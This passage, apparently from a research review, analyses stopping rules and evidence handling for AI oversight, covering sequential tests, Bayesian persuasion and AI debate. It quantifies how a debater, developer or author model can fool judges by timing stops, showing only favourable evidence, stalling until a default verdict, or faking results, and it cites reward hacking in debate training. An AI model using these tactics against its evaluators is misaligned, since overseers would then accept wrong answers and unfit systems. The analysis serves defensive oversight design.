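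The title's "free" therefore refers to power at the planned end. If the agent has only 58 passes after 100 tasks, the running probability is zero, and further testing can never lead to acceptance. A gambler who made moderate bets throughout would still have money to continue. The evaluator has to choose between the best chance of a verdict by a deadline and the option of continuing after it. Clerico and colleagues similarly find that the bet with the fastest long-run growth is generally not the best one when there is a deadline, and that the best bet depends on how much money and time are left.

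Comparisons at a fixed sample size also leave out the tasks saved by stopping early. Ramdas and colleagues argued in 2022 that an evaluator who stops at the first opportunity needs, on average, about as many observations as a fixed-length test of equal power, or fewer. An overseer with a flexible budget may therefore need no extra tasks on average, but one with a firm cap will miss more good systems unless the method accounts for the cap.

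### The Bayesian case against any correction

Many Bayesians reject correcting for repeated checks. The stopping rule principle holds that once the data are collected, the reason for stopping doesn't affect what they show. Suppose an agent passes 9 of 12 tasks. If the evaluator had planned to run exactly 12 tasks, the one-sided p-value against a pass rate of 50% is 7.3%. If the evaluator had planned to stop at the third failure, and that failure came on the twelfth task, the p-value is 3.3%. The agent did the same thing in both cases, so it seems strange that the evidence about its ability should depend on the evaluator's plan.

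Bayes' rule gives the same answer under either plan. The decision to stop depended only on results that everyone can see, so given those results it was equally probable under every hypothesis and cancels out of the likelihood ratio. If the prior is right, a judge who stops at a posterior of 95% will be right about 95% of the time, whatever the stopping rule.

de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder that illustrates this. It drew half of 40,000 experiments from a null hypothesis and half from an alternative, and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with any given odds, the two hypotheses occurred in just that proportion.

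A Bayesian judge with an ordinary prior cannot guarantee reaching a desired conclusion, true or not, by continuing to collect data. The judge's present probability equals the average of the probabilities the judge expects to hold later, so the posterior behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A judge who gives an answer a 10% chance of being correct can expect at most a 10.5% chance (0.10/0.95) of ever reaching 95% confidence in it.

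The protection can disappear with an improper prior, one whose total probability is infinite. A common example gives equal weight to every real number as the possible average. For normally distributed data, this prior gives the same 95% intervals as ordinary confidence intervals. A Bayesian who keeps collecting data until the interval excludes zero is therefore certain to succeed eventually, even if the true average is zero, just like the researcher who keeps checking a p-value.

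De Heide and Grünwald accept the argument for anyone who believes the prior enough to bet on it. They object that most Bayesian tests in practice use default priors, which are chosen for mathematical convenience. Jeffreys' prior, the standard default for a pass rate, makes a rate within one percentage point of 0% or 100% ten times as probable as a rate between 49% and 51%. Someone who believed this should accept a bet that wins 11 cents in the first case and loses a dollar in the second. They offered this bet to several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior, and most declined.

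A guarantee that averages over a prior means little if nobody believes that prior. De Heide and Grünwald therefore simulated experiments in which the true effect was a fixed, plausible size instead of a random draw from the prior. The stated odds were only somewhat off with a fixed sample size, but with optional stopping, experiments that ended early reported odds well above the correct ones. Other default priors cause a more basic difficulty because they depend on the design of the experiment. In one of De Heide and Grünwald's examples, a researcher plans to use 40 plants but checks the results after 23. The prior for 23 plants differs from the prior for 40, and the method doesn't determine which one the researcher should use to decide whether to stop.

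The two camps agree when the null hypothesis specifies a single exact distribution. The Bayes factor, which is the likelihood ratio averaged over the prior for the alternative, is then an e-value, so Ville's inequality applies even if the prior describes no one's beliefs well. Grünwald and colleagues show that most Bayes factors are not e-values when the null hypothesis covers many distributions, although a special choice of prior for the null hypothesis can usually make them e-values.

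For an overseer, the choice between these measures depends on which error matters. An overseer who starts out 90% sure that an agent is fit for use, and accepts it on reaching 95%, needs a Bayes factor of only 2.1, because the odds only have to rise from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. Ville's inequality then limits the false acceptance rate only to 47%. If nine agents in ten really are fit, few of the accepted agents will be unfit, and the overseer was right to use this rule. If a developer submits mostly unfit agents, the same rule could let through almost half of them. Since developers and debaters can influence which cases reach the overseer, a rule that limits the false acceptance rate for any mix of cases is the safer default. The posterior is still useful for deciding what to do after the evidence has been collected.

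### Choosing by what is known in advance

Every method described here requires the next piece of evidence, given everything seen so far, to follow the distribution that the hypothesis assumes. The earlier bet on a 70% pass rate shows what happens when this condition fails. Suppose an agent can solve half of all types of task, and the first nine tasks are variants of a single type. The agent has a 50% chance of passing all nine, which would turn $1 into $20.66. The false acceptance rate would then be at least 50% instead of 5%. The evaluator could avoid this by treating all nine variants as a single bet.

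The tasks don't have to be independent, as long as the calculation uses the correct probabilities given the earlier results. When the evidence is a judge's impression of an argument, those probabilities may be unknown, and a participant who selects what the judge sees can change them, as the next section explains. When the calculation does use the correct probabilities, the choice of measure depends mainly on what the overseer can decide beforehand.

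| Known or fixed in advance | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Number and times of checks, total data | O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, or Pocock's if early stopping matters more | No extra checks and no extension |
| Total data, but not the times of checks | Error spending | Results must not influence the timing of checks |
| Total data and a trusted fixed-length test | Koning and van Meer's running probability | A failed test leaves nothing to continue with |
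| Two exact hypotheses and a flexible budget | SPRT | Slow when the truth lies between the hypotheses |
| The null hypothesis only | E-process | Lower power by any given deadline |
| No hypothesis, only a quantity to estimate | Confidence sequence | Intervals 1.5 to 2 times as wide |
| A prior that the overseer would bet on | Posterior probability | No fixed limit on the false acceptance rate |

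## Working out what a participant gains from timing and from choosing the evidence

The guarantees in the previous section hold whoever decides when to stop, as long as the judge sees all the evidence as it arrives. A participant who controls only the timing can still benefit, but the overseer can calculate the maximum gain. If the participant also chooses which evidence the judge sees, the guarantees can fail, with a false acceptance rate rising from about 4% to more than 50%.

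### Control of timing only

Suppose a developer submits AI systems for approval and 30% of them are fit for use. Test results for each system arrive one at a time, and the judge sees them all. The developer can't alter or hide results but decides when testing ends. The judge then accepts the system if at least 90% confident that it is fit, and the developer profits from every acceptance. While the judge's confidence is below 90%, the developer has nothing to lose by continuing, because stopping would mean rejection. Once it reaches 90%, the developer stops, because further results could only undo the acceptance.

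Let m be the judge's prior probability and p the acceptance threshold. As the previous section explained, the average final confidence of a judge who updates correctly equals m, whatever the stopping rule. Since every acceptance requires a confidence of at least p, that average is at least p times the probability of acceptance, so:

probability of acceptance ≤ m/p

With m = 0.3 and p = 0.9, the judge accepts at most a third of the systems, or 70 out of 210. Of those 210, 63 are fit and 147 are unfit. If the judge accepts 70, each at exactly 90% confidence, one in ten acceptances is wrong, so the judge accepts all 63 fit systems and 7 of the 147 unfit ones, or 1 in 21.

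Ville's inequality also gives a limit of 1 in 21, because the odds have to rise by a factor of 21, from 3:7 to 9:1. This limit therefore holds even if the judge's prior is wrong, although the share of wrong acceptances would change.

Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, derived these formulas for situations such as a committee whose chair can't distort the discussion but decides when to end it and call a vote. In their model, stronger evidence brings the vote sooner but doesn't reduce the chair's influence, because the probability of reaching the threshold stays the same as long as no single item carries the committee far past it. Being suspicious of the chair doesn't help the members either, because they have seen all the evidence that the chair has.

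The participant gains much more when the threshold is low. With a prior of 30%, the largest possible effects are:

| Acceptance threshold | Cases accepted | Share of acceptances that are wrong | Bad cases that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 43% |
| 70% | 43% | 30% | 18% |
| 90% | 33% | 10% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 32% | 5% | 2.3% |
| 99% | 30% | 1% | 0.4% |

The top row is the main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, but only 30% are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report the full result of an investigation but can choose its design. The best design for the prosecutor incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing the investigation's exact design and that only 30%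 are guilty.

A participant doesn't need to design a whole investigation to achieve this. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) proves that when research is free and delay is harmless, a participant who can only continue or stop an honest stream of evidence does as well as one who designs the whole investigation. *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* (Ni, Shen and Tang, 2023) shows that a participant limited to certain experiments can sometimes gain by running several in sequence and choosing each one according to the judge's current belief. Restricting a participant to small, honest tests therefore doesn't necessarily remove the advantage.

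An overseer can reduce the advantage by ending the process when the evidence is unfavorable to the system. If the judge rejects a system as soon as confidence that it is fit falls to 10%, the probability of acceptance under Brocas and Carrillo's formula is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 25%. Unfit systems then pass 3.6% of the time instead of 4.8%, but a quarter of fit systems fail.

The advantage exists because the judge's decision changes abruptly at a threshold. Brocas and Carrillo point out that a chair gains nothing from controlling the debate if the probability of a favourable vote rises in proportion to the quality the debate reveals. The average final confidence is m under any stopping rule, so a participant whose reward is proportional to that confidence can't raise their average reward by choosing when to stop, which later contracts can use.

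### Who should hold the right to stop

A judge who reasons correctly can still run a process that is worthless to the overseer. Suppose accepting a fit system does one unit of good and accepting an unfit one does nine units of harm. The expected benefit and harm are then equal at 90% confidence, the lowest level at which accepting makes sense. With that threshold, the 63 correct acceptances among the 210 systems bring 63 units of benefit and the 7 wrong ones do 63 units of harm, so the overseer could have done equally well by rejecting everything. A threshold of 95% would leave a net benefit of about 33 units, and one of 99% about 57.

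The difficulty is keeping to the higher threshold. If the developer stops at 91% and no more evidence can come, accepting is better than rejecting, and a developer who expects the overseer to give in will stop there. Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of allocating the right to stop, which they match to periods in the history of US drug regulation:

| Arrangement | Historical parallel | Effect |
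|---|---|---|
| The participant makes one final request, which the evaluator can only accept or reject | From 1905, a council of doctors could decline to endorse a drug but couldn't demand more research | Acceptance comes at the break-even point |
| The evaluator can ask for more evidence but can't commit to a standard | After a 1938 law, regulators could demand further data | The standard is higher, but the participant gives up sooner after bad results |
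| The evaluator commits to a standard at the start | After 1962, regulators set standards for each stage of testing | The standard is lower than without commitment, and both sides do better |

If research is free and delay is harmless, the evaluator can get nearly complete information by committing to a very high standard of evidence. If the participant pays for research, too high a standard discourages the participant from doing it. The evaluator can then gain by promising to accept somewhat weaker evidence, because the participant will continue longer after a poor start.

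Henry and Ottaviani find that when research or delay is costly enough, the two sides' combined benefit can be greatest if the participant holds the right to stop. Fewer good products then fail for lack of evidence. However, the combined benefit includes the participant's profit from approval, even when the product is bad. An overseer who gives that profit no weight should commit to a standard in advance and set it low enough that developers of good systems still find testing worthwhile.

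A chair who stops at a favourable moment also gains little if an opponent can immediately add more evidence. According to USC, Brocas and Carrillo found in the published version of their work that competition between sources of information shrinks this influence and can remove it. The competition may be uneven, though. In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey model two adversaries who pay for public evidence. When one side's costs rise, that side collects less and the other collects more. Participants in a laboratory experiment behaved much as the model predicts, making mistakes in about 15% of decisions. In an AI debate, a debater with a smaller budget might likewise fail to answer an opponent's well-timed lead.

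### Control of the evidence as well

In a second example, a judge starts at even odds that an answer is right and accepts it once the odds reach 19 to 1. Each item of evidence favours the true verdict with probability 0.6 and the false one with probability 0.4. An item in the answer's favour therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and an item against the answer cancels it. Seven net items in favour bring the odds to about 17 to 1 and eight bring them to 25.6 to 1, so the judge accepts the answer and the process ends at eight.

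If the items are presented honestly, a wrong answer seldom gains eight net favourable items. Let x be the probability that a wrong answer ever gains one. The next item is favourable with probability 0.4, which achieves this immediately. With probability 0.6 it is unfavourable, and the answer must then gain two net favourable items, which has probability x². So x = 0.4 + 0.6x², and the applicable solution is x = 2/3. The probability of gaining eight is therefore (2/3)⁸, or about 3.9%, even if the participant can continue forever and stop at will.

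Now suppose the participant privately holds 20 items and shows only the favourable ones, and the judge takes them at face value. The participant succeeds if at least eight items are favourable. When the answer is wrong, each item is favourable with probability 0.4, so the participant holds eight favourable items on average and has enough to succeed 58% of the time. If the participant had shown the same 20 items in random order without leaving any out, the wrong answer would have reached the limit only 1.1% of the time.

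The guarantee fails because the judge uses the wrong likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1.5 is correct for an item that the judge would see whatever it showed. But a participant with 20 items can almost always find one that favours the answer, whether the answer is right or wrong, so the first item shown has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. In the earlier betting game, this means that every item shown multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 and the losing bets never take place. The game is no longer fair under the null hypothesis, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply.

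Requiring the participant to disclose everything eventually doesn't solve this if the participant chooses the order. A participant who must present all 20 items can put the favourable ones first. If eight are favourable, the judge accepts the answer before seeing an unfavourable item. The success rate is again 58%, although the participant would have shown the rest if asked.

Tests designed for optional stopping have the same weakness. Steinhilber (2024), in *The Dark Side of Sequential Testing*, simulated a researcher who uses the SPRT and wants it to favour the alternative hypothesis. The researcher's methods included:

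- running several sequential tests in parallel
- analysing subgroups or removing outliers when this helped
- changing the expected size of the effect
- reordering the observations
- removing data points that lowered the likelihood ratio

In *The Dark Side of Sequential Testing*, single methods of manipulation and moderate combinations of them raised a nominal 5% error rate to between 6% and 19%, and extreme filtering of data raised it to 99%. The manipulation also exaggerated the estimated effects, reduced the sample needed and left fewer tests undecided. An overseer who judged a stopping rule by how quickly and how often it reached a clear verdict would think the manipulated tests were working better.

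### What a judge who expects selection should infer

A judge who knows that the participant may hide evidence should consider how easily a wrong answer could have produced the same display. This depends on how many items the participant had to choose from. The right-hand column below gives the likelihood ratio of learning only that the participant could produce eight favourable items:

| Items held | Wrong answer has at least eight favourable | Right answer has at least eight favourable | Likelihood ratio |
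|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.07% | 1.7% | 25.6 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 17% | 13.6 |
| 12 | 5.7% | 44% | 7.6 |
| 15 | 21% | 79% | 3.7 |
| 20 | 58% | 98% | 1.7 |
| 30 | 96% | almost 100% | 1.05 |

If the participant had 20 items to choose from, eight favourable ones should raise a judge's confidence from 50% to about 63%, but a judge who took them at face value would reach 96%.

A judge who knows the number of items can do better by treating every missing item as unfavourable. To finish eight ahead, the participant then has to show 14 favourable items out of the 20. A participant who holds 14 has reason to show them all, and no participant gains by hiding items. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts made this argument in general form in 1986. Brocas and Carrillo use it to show that, when the judge can verify the evidence and knows what the participant wants, private evidence gives a participant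 no more influence than control of timing alone.

The argument is weaker when the judge doesn't know how long the participant searched. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models an agent who pays for each attempt to find a favourable argument, hides the failures, and decides after each attempt whether to try again. The decision maker can work out the agent's plan but not the number of failures, so it can no longer learn everything by being sceptical. Favourable arguments can still persuade the decision maker if it demands enough of them. Failures are more common when the agent's claim is wrong, and each one makes the agent less hopeful, so an agent with a wrong claim is more likely to give up before finding enough.

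The required number rises with the value of success to the agent and falls with the cost of searching. The same set of arguments is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from a participant who has more to gain or can generate arguments more easily. Felgenhauer and Schulte also consider a limit on how many arguments the agent can present. Under such a limit, if the agent's stakes are too high or the search cost is too low, no permitted number of arguments can persuade a rational decision maker. This is a concern for debates with short turns, because a language model can privately draft and discard many arguments using little compute.

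Private search can sometimes help a judge who responds correctly. In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017), the sender can also choose how accurate each experiment is. Persuasion is then less likely than with public experiments, and the receiver gets better information. But real evaluators may not respond correctly. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which people playing researchers could manipulate which sample an evaluator saw. The researchers behaved as theory predicted, but the evaluators deviated significantly, and the researchers always benefited from this ability. It is therefore risky to let participants select evidence and count on judges to discount it.

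Raising the standard of proof is another natural response, but it can lead a participant to fabricate evidence instead of selecting it. *The face value of arguments with and without manipulation* (Felgenhauer and Xu, 2021) compares selection with fabrication. The following numbers illustrate the paper's simplest case, in which only one test is possible. A participant's claim is right 30% of the time. Acceptance adds 1 to the participant's payoff whether or not the claim is right, running a test subtracts 0.1, and faking a result subtracts 0.72.

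- If the overseer requires a test that is 75% accurate, it comes out favourable 40% of the time (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25). The participant's expected gain is 0.30.
- If the overseer requires a test that is 90% accurate, it comes out favourable 34% of the time, and the expected gain falls to 0.24.
- Faking always produces a favourable result, for a gain of 0.28.

The participant runs the less accurate test honestly but fakes the more accurate one. The stricter requirement reduces the overseer's accuracy from 75% to 30%, because the overseer now accepts every claim. Felgenhauer and Xu conclude that standards should be no higher for evidence that participants can fake than for evidence they can't. Making fabrication harder, for example by rerunning some of the tests, lets the overseer demand stronger evidence.

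Making every test public can also discourage testing. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a regulator who must decide by a deadline whether to withdraw a product. The company also wants to withdraw a product that is certainly unsafe, but it tolerates more risk than the regulator. If the regulator currently favours keeping the product and sees every test, the company may stop testing, because mildly bad news could be enough for the regulator to withdraw it. If tests are private, the company keeps testing and reports the result if it shows that the product is definitely unsafe. In this case, private testing is better for both sides if their standards differ widely, but worse for the regulator if their standards are close. An overseer who can require a fixed set of public tests avoids this trade-off, because the company can no longer respond by testing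 less.

### What an opponent restores

In the 20-item example, the judge may not know how many items exist, but an opponent who holds the same items can present the unfavourable ones. If the two sides take turns presenting one item each, neither can get more than one item ahead until the other runs out. The side with more items then presents its surplus, so a wrong answer wins only if at least 14 of the 20 items favour it. This happens with probability 0.65%, compared with 58% when the participant presents alone.

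The opponent can help without finding every unfavourable item. If it independently finds each one with probability one half, a wrong answer succeeds about 7% of the time. That is much lower than the rate with no opponent, but higher than the 3.9% rate with honest evidence.

This works only if the opponent can reply before the process ends. If the participant can present eight items in one turn and the judge stops at odds of 19 to 1, the opponent never speaks, and the success rate returns to 58%. An opponent also can't help if both sides lack the same evidence or both benefit from the same verdict.

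Even a fully informed opponent often fails to get a decision. Falling eight items behind would justify rejecting an answer at odds of 19 to 1, but in the alternating exchange a wrong answer falls that far behind only 25% of the time. In about 74% of exchanges, the items run out without a verdict, and the result depends on how the overseer treats undecided cases.

### Gaining by prolonging the process

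A participant who is ahead benefits from an early stop, but one who expects to lose, or who benefits while the matter is undecided, may prefer delay. A participant who delays can make the judge spend more time and effort until the judge gives up, or can use up the rounds until a cap ends the process.

Brocas and Carrillo let the decision maker pay to learn the truth. The participant then has to supply evidence until paying is no longer worthwhile, so the participant's influence grows with the cost of checking and disappears when checking is free. In the approval example, a fit system brings one unit of benefit and an unfit one does nine units of harm. If a conclusive check costs c, a judge who believes the system is fit with probability q expects to gain q − c by checking and accepting only a fit system, and q − 9(1 − q) by accepting without checking. The judge therefore stops checking when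 q reaches 1 − c/9.

When the check costs 0.09 units, the judge accepts a system without it only at 99% confidence or higher. If the participant raises that cost tenfold, the threshold falls to 90%, and the proportion of unfit systems that can pass rises from 0.4% to 4.8%. A participant could raise the cost by burying the relevant evidence in long answers or by adding rounds that settle nothing. This works best when the judge's confidence is already near the threshold, because a judge who gives up at low confidence will reject the system.

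A cap removes the need to persuade the judge at all if its default outcome is favourable. Suppose the second example has a cap of 20 honest items, and the judge accepts or rejects earlier if either verdict gets eight items ahead. A wrong answer reaches acceptance 1% of the time and rejection 29% of the time, leaving 70% undecided. The default then has a large effect:

| Outcome at the cap | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
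|---|---|---|
| Reject | 1% | 29% |
| Accept if more items favour the answer | 13% | 76% |
| Accept | 71% | 99% |

These figures assume that every turn contains real evidence. If a participant can fill all 20 turns with material that favours neither verdict, accepting undecided answers by default lets every wrong answer through. Rejecting them by default removes that participant's reason to stall but gives an opponent one, because right answers are also rejected if the turns run out without a verdict. Where both sides can waste turns, the overseer can send undecided cases to a different judge or a longer process, so that neither side can count on a favourable default.

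In monitoring, the participant may want to delay an alarm. Budkuley and Choudhari (2026), in *Interactive Bayesian Deception under Strategic Timing*, give the example of a fund that wants time to sell a failing asset before a rating agency notices. The fund designs the signals the agency sees. The agency decides when to act, weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of delay, and can pay for probes such as forensic audits.

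In a numerical example from the same work, the receiver initially puts the probability of a change at 20% and acts at once if it reaches 30%. A sender who wants delay can provide no information. A sender who wants immediate action can raise the probability to 30% two thirds of the time, which is again the m/p limit (0.2/0.3). The example is weak evidence about deception, because the sender is rewarded only when the early action is correct, and full honesty would earn the same reward.

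Budkuley and Choudhari also show that the sender can do no better when the receiver adapts the probes to the evidence than when the probes are fixed in advance. This supports letting an oversight judge ask a specific question or order a particular test when a participant's turns stop being informative.

### A worksheet for each participant

An overseer can find most of these opportunities before the process starts by answering four questions about each participant, including critics, opponents and the developer's own staff as well as the system under review.

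1. Who sees the running score? A participant who sees it can stop at a favourable moment. One who doesn't see it may still be able to estimate it from the judge's questions.
2. Who supplies the next item? If a fixed procedure does, the m/p limit applies. If the participant does, write down how many items the participant could have searched through, who can present the missing ones, and whether that person can reply before the end.
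3. Who can end the process? Include indirect ways, such as conceding, agreeing, declaring the work finished or pushing the judge past a threshold.
4. What happens at the cap? Write down who benefits from the default and who can use up turns without adding evidence.

For a participant with control of timing only, enter the prior and the threshold into m/p and check whether the resulting error is tolerable. For one who also selects evidence, simulate the process with the most favourable selection and order the rules permit. The table applies the questions to four possible set-ups:

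| Participant | Sees the score | Supplies the next item | Can end the process | At the cap | Main opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debater before a judge who announces confidence and stops at 95% | Yes | Yes, for one side | Indirectly, by convincing the judge | The side ahead wins | Present the best items before the opponent can reply |
| Author model in a loop that stops when drafts are stable | No, but it controls how much each draft changes | Yes | Yes, by changing little | The overseer accepts the last draft | End early with a weak draft, or continue until the cap |
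| Developer testing a system already on sale | Yes | Yes | Yes | The system stays on sale | Select results, stop early or delay |
| Agent tested on randomly chosen tasks, with hidden scores | No | No | Only its own attempt at each task | Unfinished tasks count as failures | Little from timing or selection |

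## Deciding when a debate ends

A debater can gain an advantage by presenting evidence selectively. An opponent with the same evidence can undo most of that advantage, but only by replying before the debate ends. A stopping rule therefore has to give the opponent a chance to reply, as well as limit the judge's errors.

Researchers use "debate" for two processes. In an adversarial debate, the debaters defend different answers, and each gains only if the judge picks its answer. In a cooperative discussion, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and each tries to be right. Most experiments on stopping rules concern cooperative discussions, in which no participant gains from an early or late end. Error rates are probably higher in adversarial debates than in these experiments.

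### Fixed length

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the original debate proposal into a mathematical model in which debates have a fixed length. The debaters alternate until each has made N arguments, and every argument reveals one true fact. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing it. Neither debater can change when the debate ends, but a debater who knows when it will end can still plan for it.

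Nobody can answer the final argument in a debate, and Kovařík and Carey note that a debater who is certain the opponent can't react can get away with much bolder claims. They suggest randomising who speaks first or having both sides speak at once. They also suggest testing whether swapping the order of speakers would change the rewards much. If it would, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each turn simultaneously, because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker. This treats the two sides equally, but each side's last statement still goes unanswered.

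A debater can also waste the opponent's turns. In one of Kovařík and Carey's examples, a debater reveals an unlikely problem with the right answer, and an equally unlikely fact resolves it. The judge abandons the right answer until the opponent spends a turn revealing that fact. Some problems take several turns to resolve, so a debater with enough of them can leave one unresolved when the debate ends.

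The debate also has to be long enough for the question. N rounds are enough if the answer depends on at most N facts, because an honest debater can reveal them all, but with even one more fact the result can be as wrong as possible. For example, a debater may need ten turns to prove that ten safety conditions all hold, while an opponent who falsely denies this only has to talk about other things.

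These results favour long debates, but an experiment by Elasky and colleagues on programming and logic tasks found little benefit from extra rounds. A model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, both gave rebuttals, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, the researchers removed the rebuttals, leaving the judge with only the solution and the critic's opening statement. The judge reached the same verdict as it had with the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time.

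In the two pairings where debate did not help, judges were less careful when transcripts were shorter. Among the correct verdicts the researchers examined, the judge had checked the claims itself in 31% with rebuttals and 16% without them in one pairing, and in 53% with rebuttals and 25% without them in the other.

Nobody had trained these debaters to win under a rule that allows only one critique. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal caution in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that later speeches might still matter under optimisation pressure. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that they do in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to play both author and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When they weakened the judge further, the Gemini model learned to exploit the judge's errors sooner, but adding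 a rebuttal by the author offset at least part of this effect.

Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the length of critiques and rebuttals, though not of the author's original solution. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from fully explaining complicated objections. Fixing the number of rounds therefore gives little protection if the debaters can write as much as they like in each reply.

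### Endings that the judge chooses

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people debated questions about short stories that the judge had not read. The debaters could quote from the story. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer, which the debaters could see, and chose whether to stop. The judge's score was:

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

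The first term rewards judges for stating their real beliefs. The second gives them a reason to stop when they expect another round to improve the first term by less than 0.05. This penalty is small. A well-calibrated judge who is 95% sure would gain 0.29 points on average from learning the answer for certain, which is almost six times the penalty for one round. The penalty for a round that settled the question would exceed the expected gain only if the judge were already more than about 99.4% sure.

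However, the judges were overconfident. When they were at least 95% confident at the end of a debate between people, they were right only 88% of the time. A judge who is 95% confident but right 88% of the time expects to gain only 0.29 points from learning the answer, but would gain 0.58 on average. Such a judge will stop too early even under a well-designed penalty.

Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. The researchers did not penalize length because they did not want to give a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose faster. Debaters still have preferences about length, because if the judge updates correctly, each informative round tends to raise the score of the debater with the right answer and lower the other's. The debater with the wrong answer therefore benefits if the judge expects nothing useful from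 another round, and might encourage that belief by repeating old evidence or insisting that only a matter of interpretation remains.

It is unclear how well this would work. The researchers also ran debates between two copies of GPT-4, in which 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% in debates between people. The GPT-4 debates gave the judge almost no information per round, yet they lasted 3.8 rounds on average, compared with 2.7 for debates between people. The judges seem to have accepted further penalties in the hope of better evidence. With the penalties included, judges of GPT-4 debates scored worse on average than if they had stopped at the start and given each answer 50%.

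Judges were wrong in about 24 of the 154 debates between people. In about six of these (a quarter), the judge had stopped after one round, and in about two more (8%), the judge had stopped immediately after switching to the other answer. In either case, a debater had no chance to refute the reasoning that decided the debate. The researchers suggest requiring at least one more round after the first round and after any switch. The numbers are small, and some correct verdicts presumably also came after one round, so they don't show how many mistakes this would prevent. But the requirement adds little to the length of a debate, and it removes a debater's easiest way to benefit from a sudden change in the judge's opinion.

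### Stopping when the trailing side cannot catch up

A sports match is effectively over when the losing team can no longer win in the time left. Kovařík and Carey give a similar rule for debates in which each argument is independent evidence, so that the logarithms of the likelihood ratios add up. Suppose each debater has N turns and always uses the strongest remaining argument. If a debater's n-th argument has strength s, none of the later ones can be stronger, so the remaining turns can add at most:

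(N − n) × s

The overseer can end the debate without changing the winner when the most the trailing side could still gain is less than the other side's lead. Unlike with a confidence threshold, neither side can benefit from an early end under this rule, as long as the debaters present their strongest arguments first.

In the following example, one point doubles the odds in favour of an answer, and the judge starts at even odds. Each debater has five arguments. Debater A's are worth 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 points, and debater B's are worth 6, 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. With all ten arguments, B wins by 10.5 points to 8. If both lead with their strongest arguments, the debate goes like this:

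| Round | A's argument | B's argument | Lead | Most that A can still add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | B by 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | B by 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | B by 3.5 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

The debate can safely end after three rounds. Now suppose B saves its best arguments for later and opens with one worth 0.5 points. A leads by 2.5 points after the first round, and by the formula, B can gain at most 4 × 0.5 = 2 more. The overseer stops the debate and declares A the winner at odds of almost 6 to 1, although the full debate would have ended at the same odds in favour of B.

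If B has the right answer but opens weakly, ending the debate early harms the overseer as well as B, because the overseer accepts a wrong answer. A debater who knows the rule has good reason to start with its best argument, but an honest one might still open weakly because it misjudges what will persuade the judge, or because its best argument is a reply to something A has not yet said. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts in the short-story debates, the debater with the right answer had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. A could also exploit the rule by drawing B into a minor dispute at the start, because a weak reply from B lowers the estimate of what B has left to argue.

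The rule can also fail when arguments are not independent. Kovařík and Carey describe a question whose answer depends on whether the number of true statements in a list is odd or even. The judge stays at 50% until the last statement is revealed and settles the question. The early arguments have zero strength, so the formula would predict that later arguments cannot change the judge's belief.

One repair is to replace s with the greatest strength any argument could plausibly have. With a ceiling of 6 points, B could still gain as many as 24 more points after its weak opening, so the debate would continue. This is safer but rarely saves many rounds. Another repair, which usually takes fewer rounds, is to warn the trailing side that the debate is about to end and allow one more round. B would then use its 6-point argument. Even if A added its 2-point argument, B would lead by 6.5 to 5.

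### Stopping on agreement

In a cooperative discussion, the simplest rule is to stop when all the models give the same answer. Wang and colleagues tested this with three models from different developers, which discussed ten-option exam questions in eight subjects. The models answered independently and then revised their answers in three further rounds. They initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions. By the final round, all three had agreed on the same wrong answer to 469 of these, the 23.9% mentioned earlier. The rate ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law.

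Agreement was much more reliable when it existed from the start. The models agreed on 2,195 questions before the discussion, and only 117 of these (5.3%) ended in unanimous error, out of 586 such errors in total. The disputed questions were probably harder, so the discussion did not necessarily cause the whole difference. Even so, an overseer should record each model's answer before it sees the others and treat later agreement as weaker evidence.

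In *FREE-MAD*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) attribute such errors partly to conformity, models' tendency to adopt the majority's answer. They also point out that ending a debate early prevents a correct answer from emerging later. Their method instead scores every answer given during the debate. An answer gains points when a model adopts it and loses points when a model abandons it, and changes in later rounds count for less. They report that this method resists attacks better than existing methods do. But a model with access to the scoring rule could start with the right answer and then abandon it to lower that answer's score.

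Wang and colleagues keep the discussion but add a check on whether to act on its result. Their method averages the probabilities that the models assign to each option. It then uses conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to set a threshold that the right option's average probability reaches about 95% of the time. For a new question, the method keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If only one remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none remain, a person reviews the whole case.

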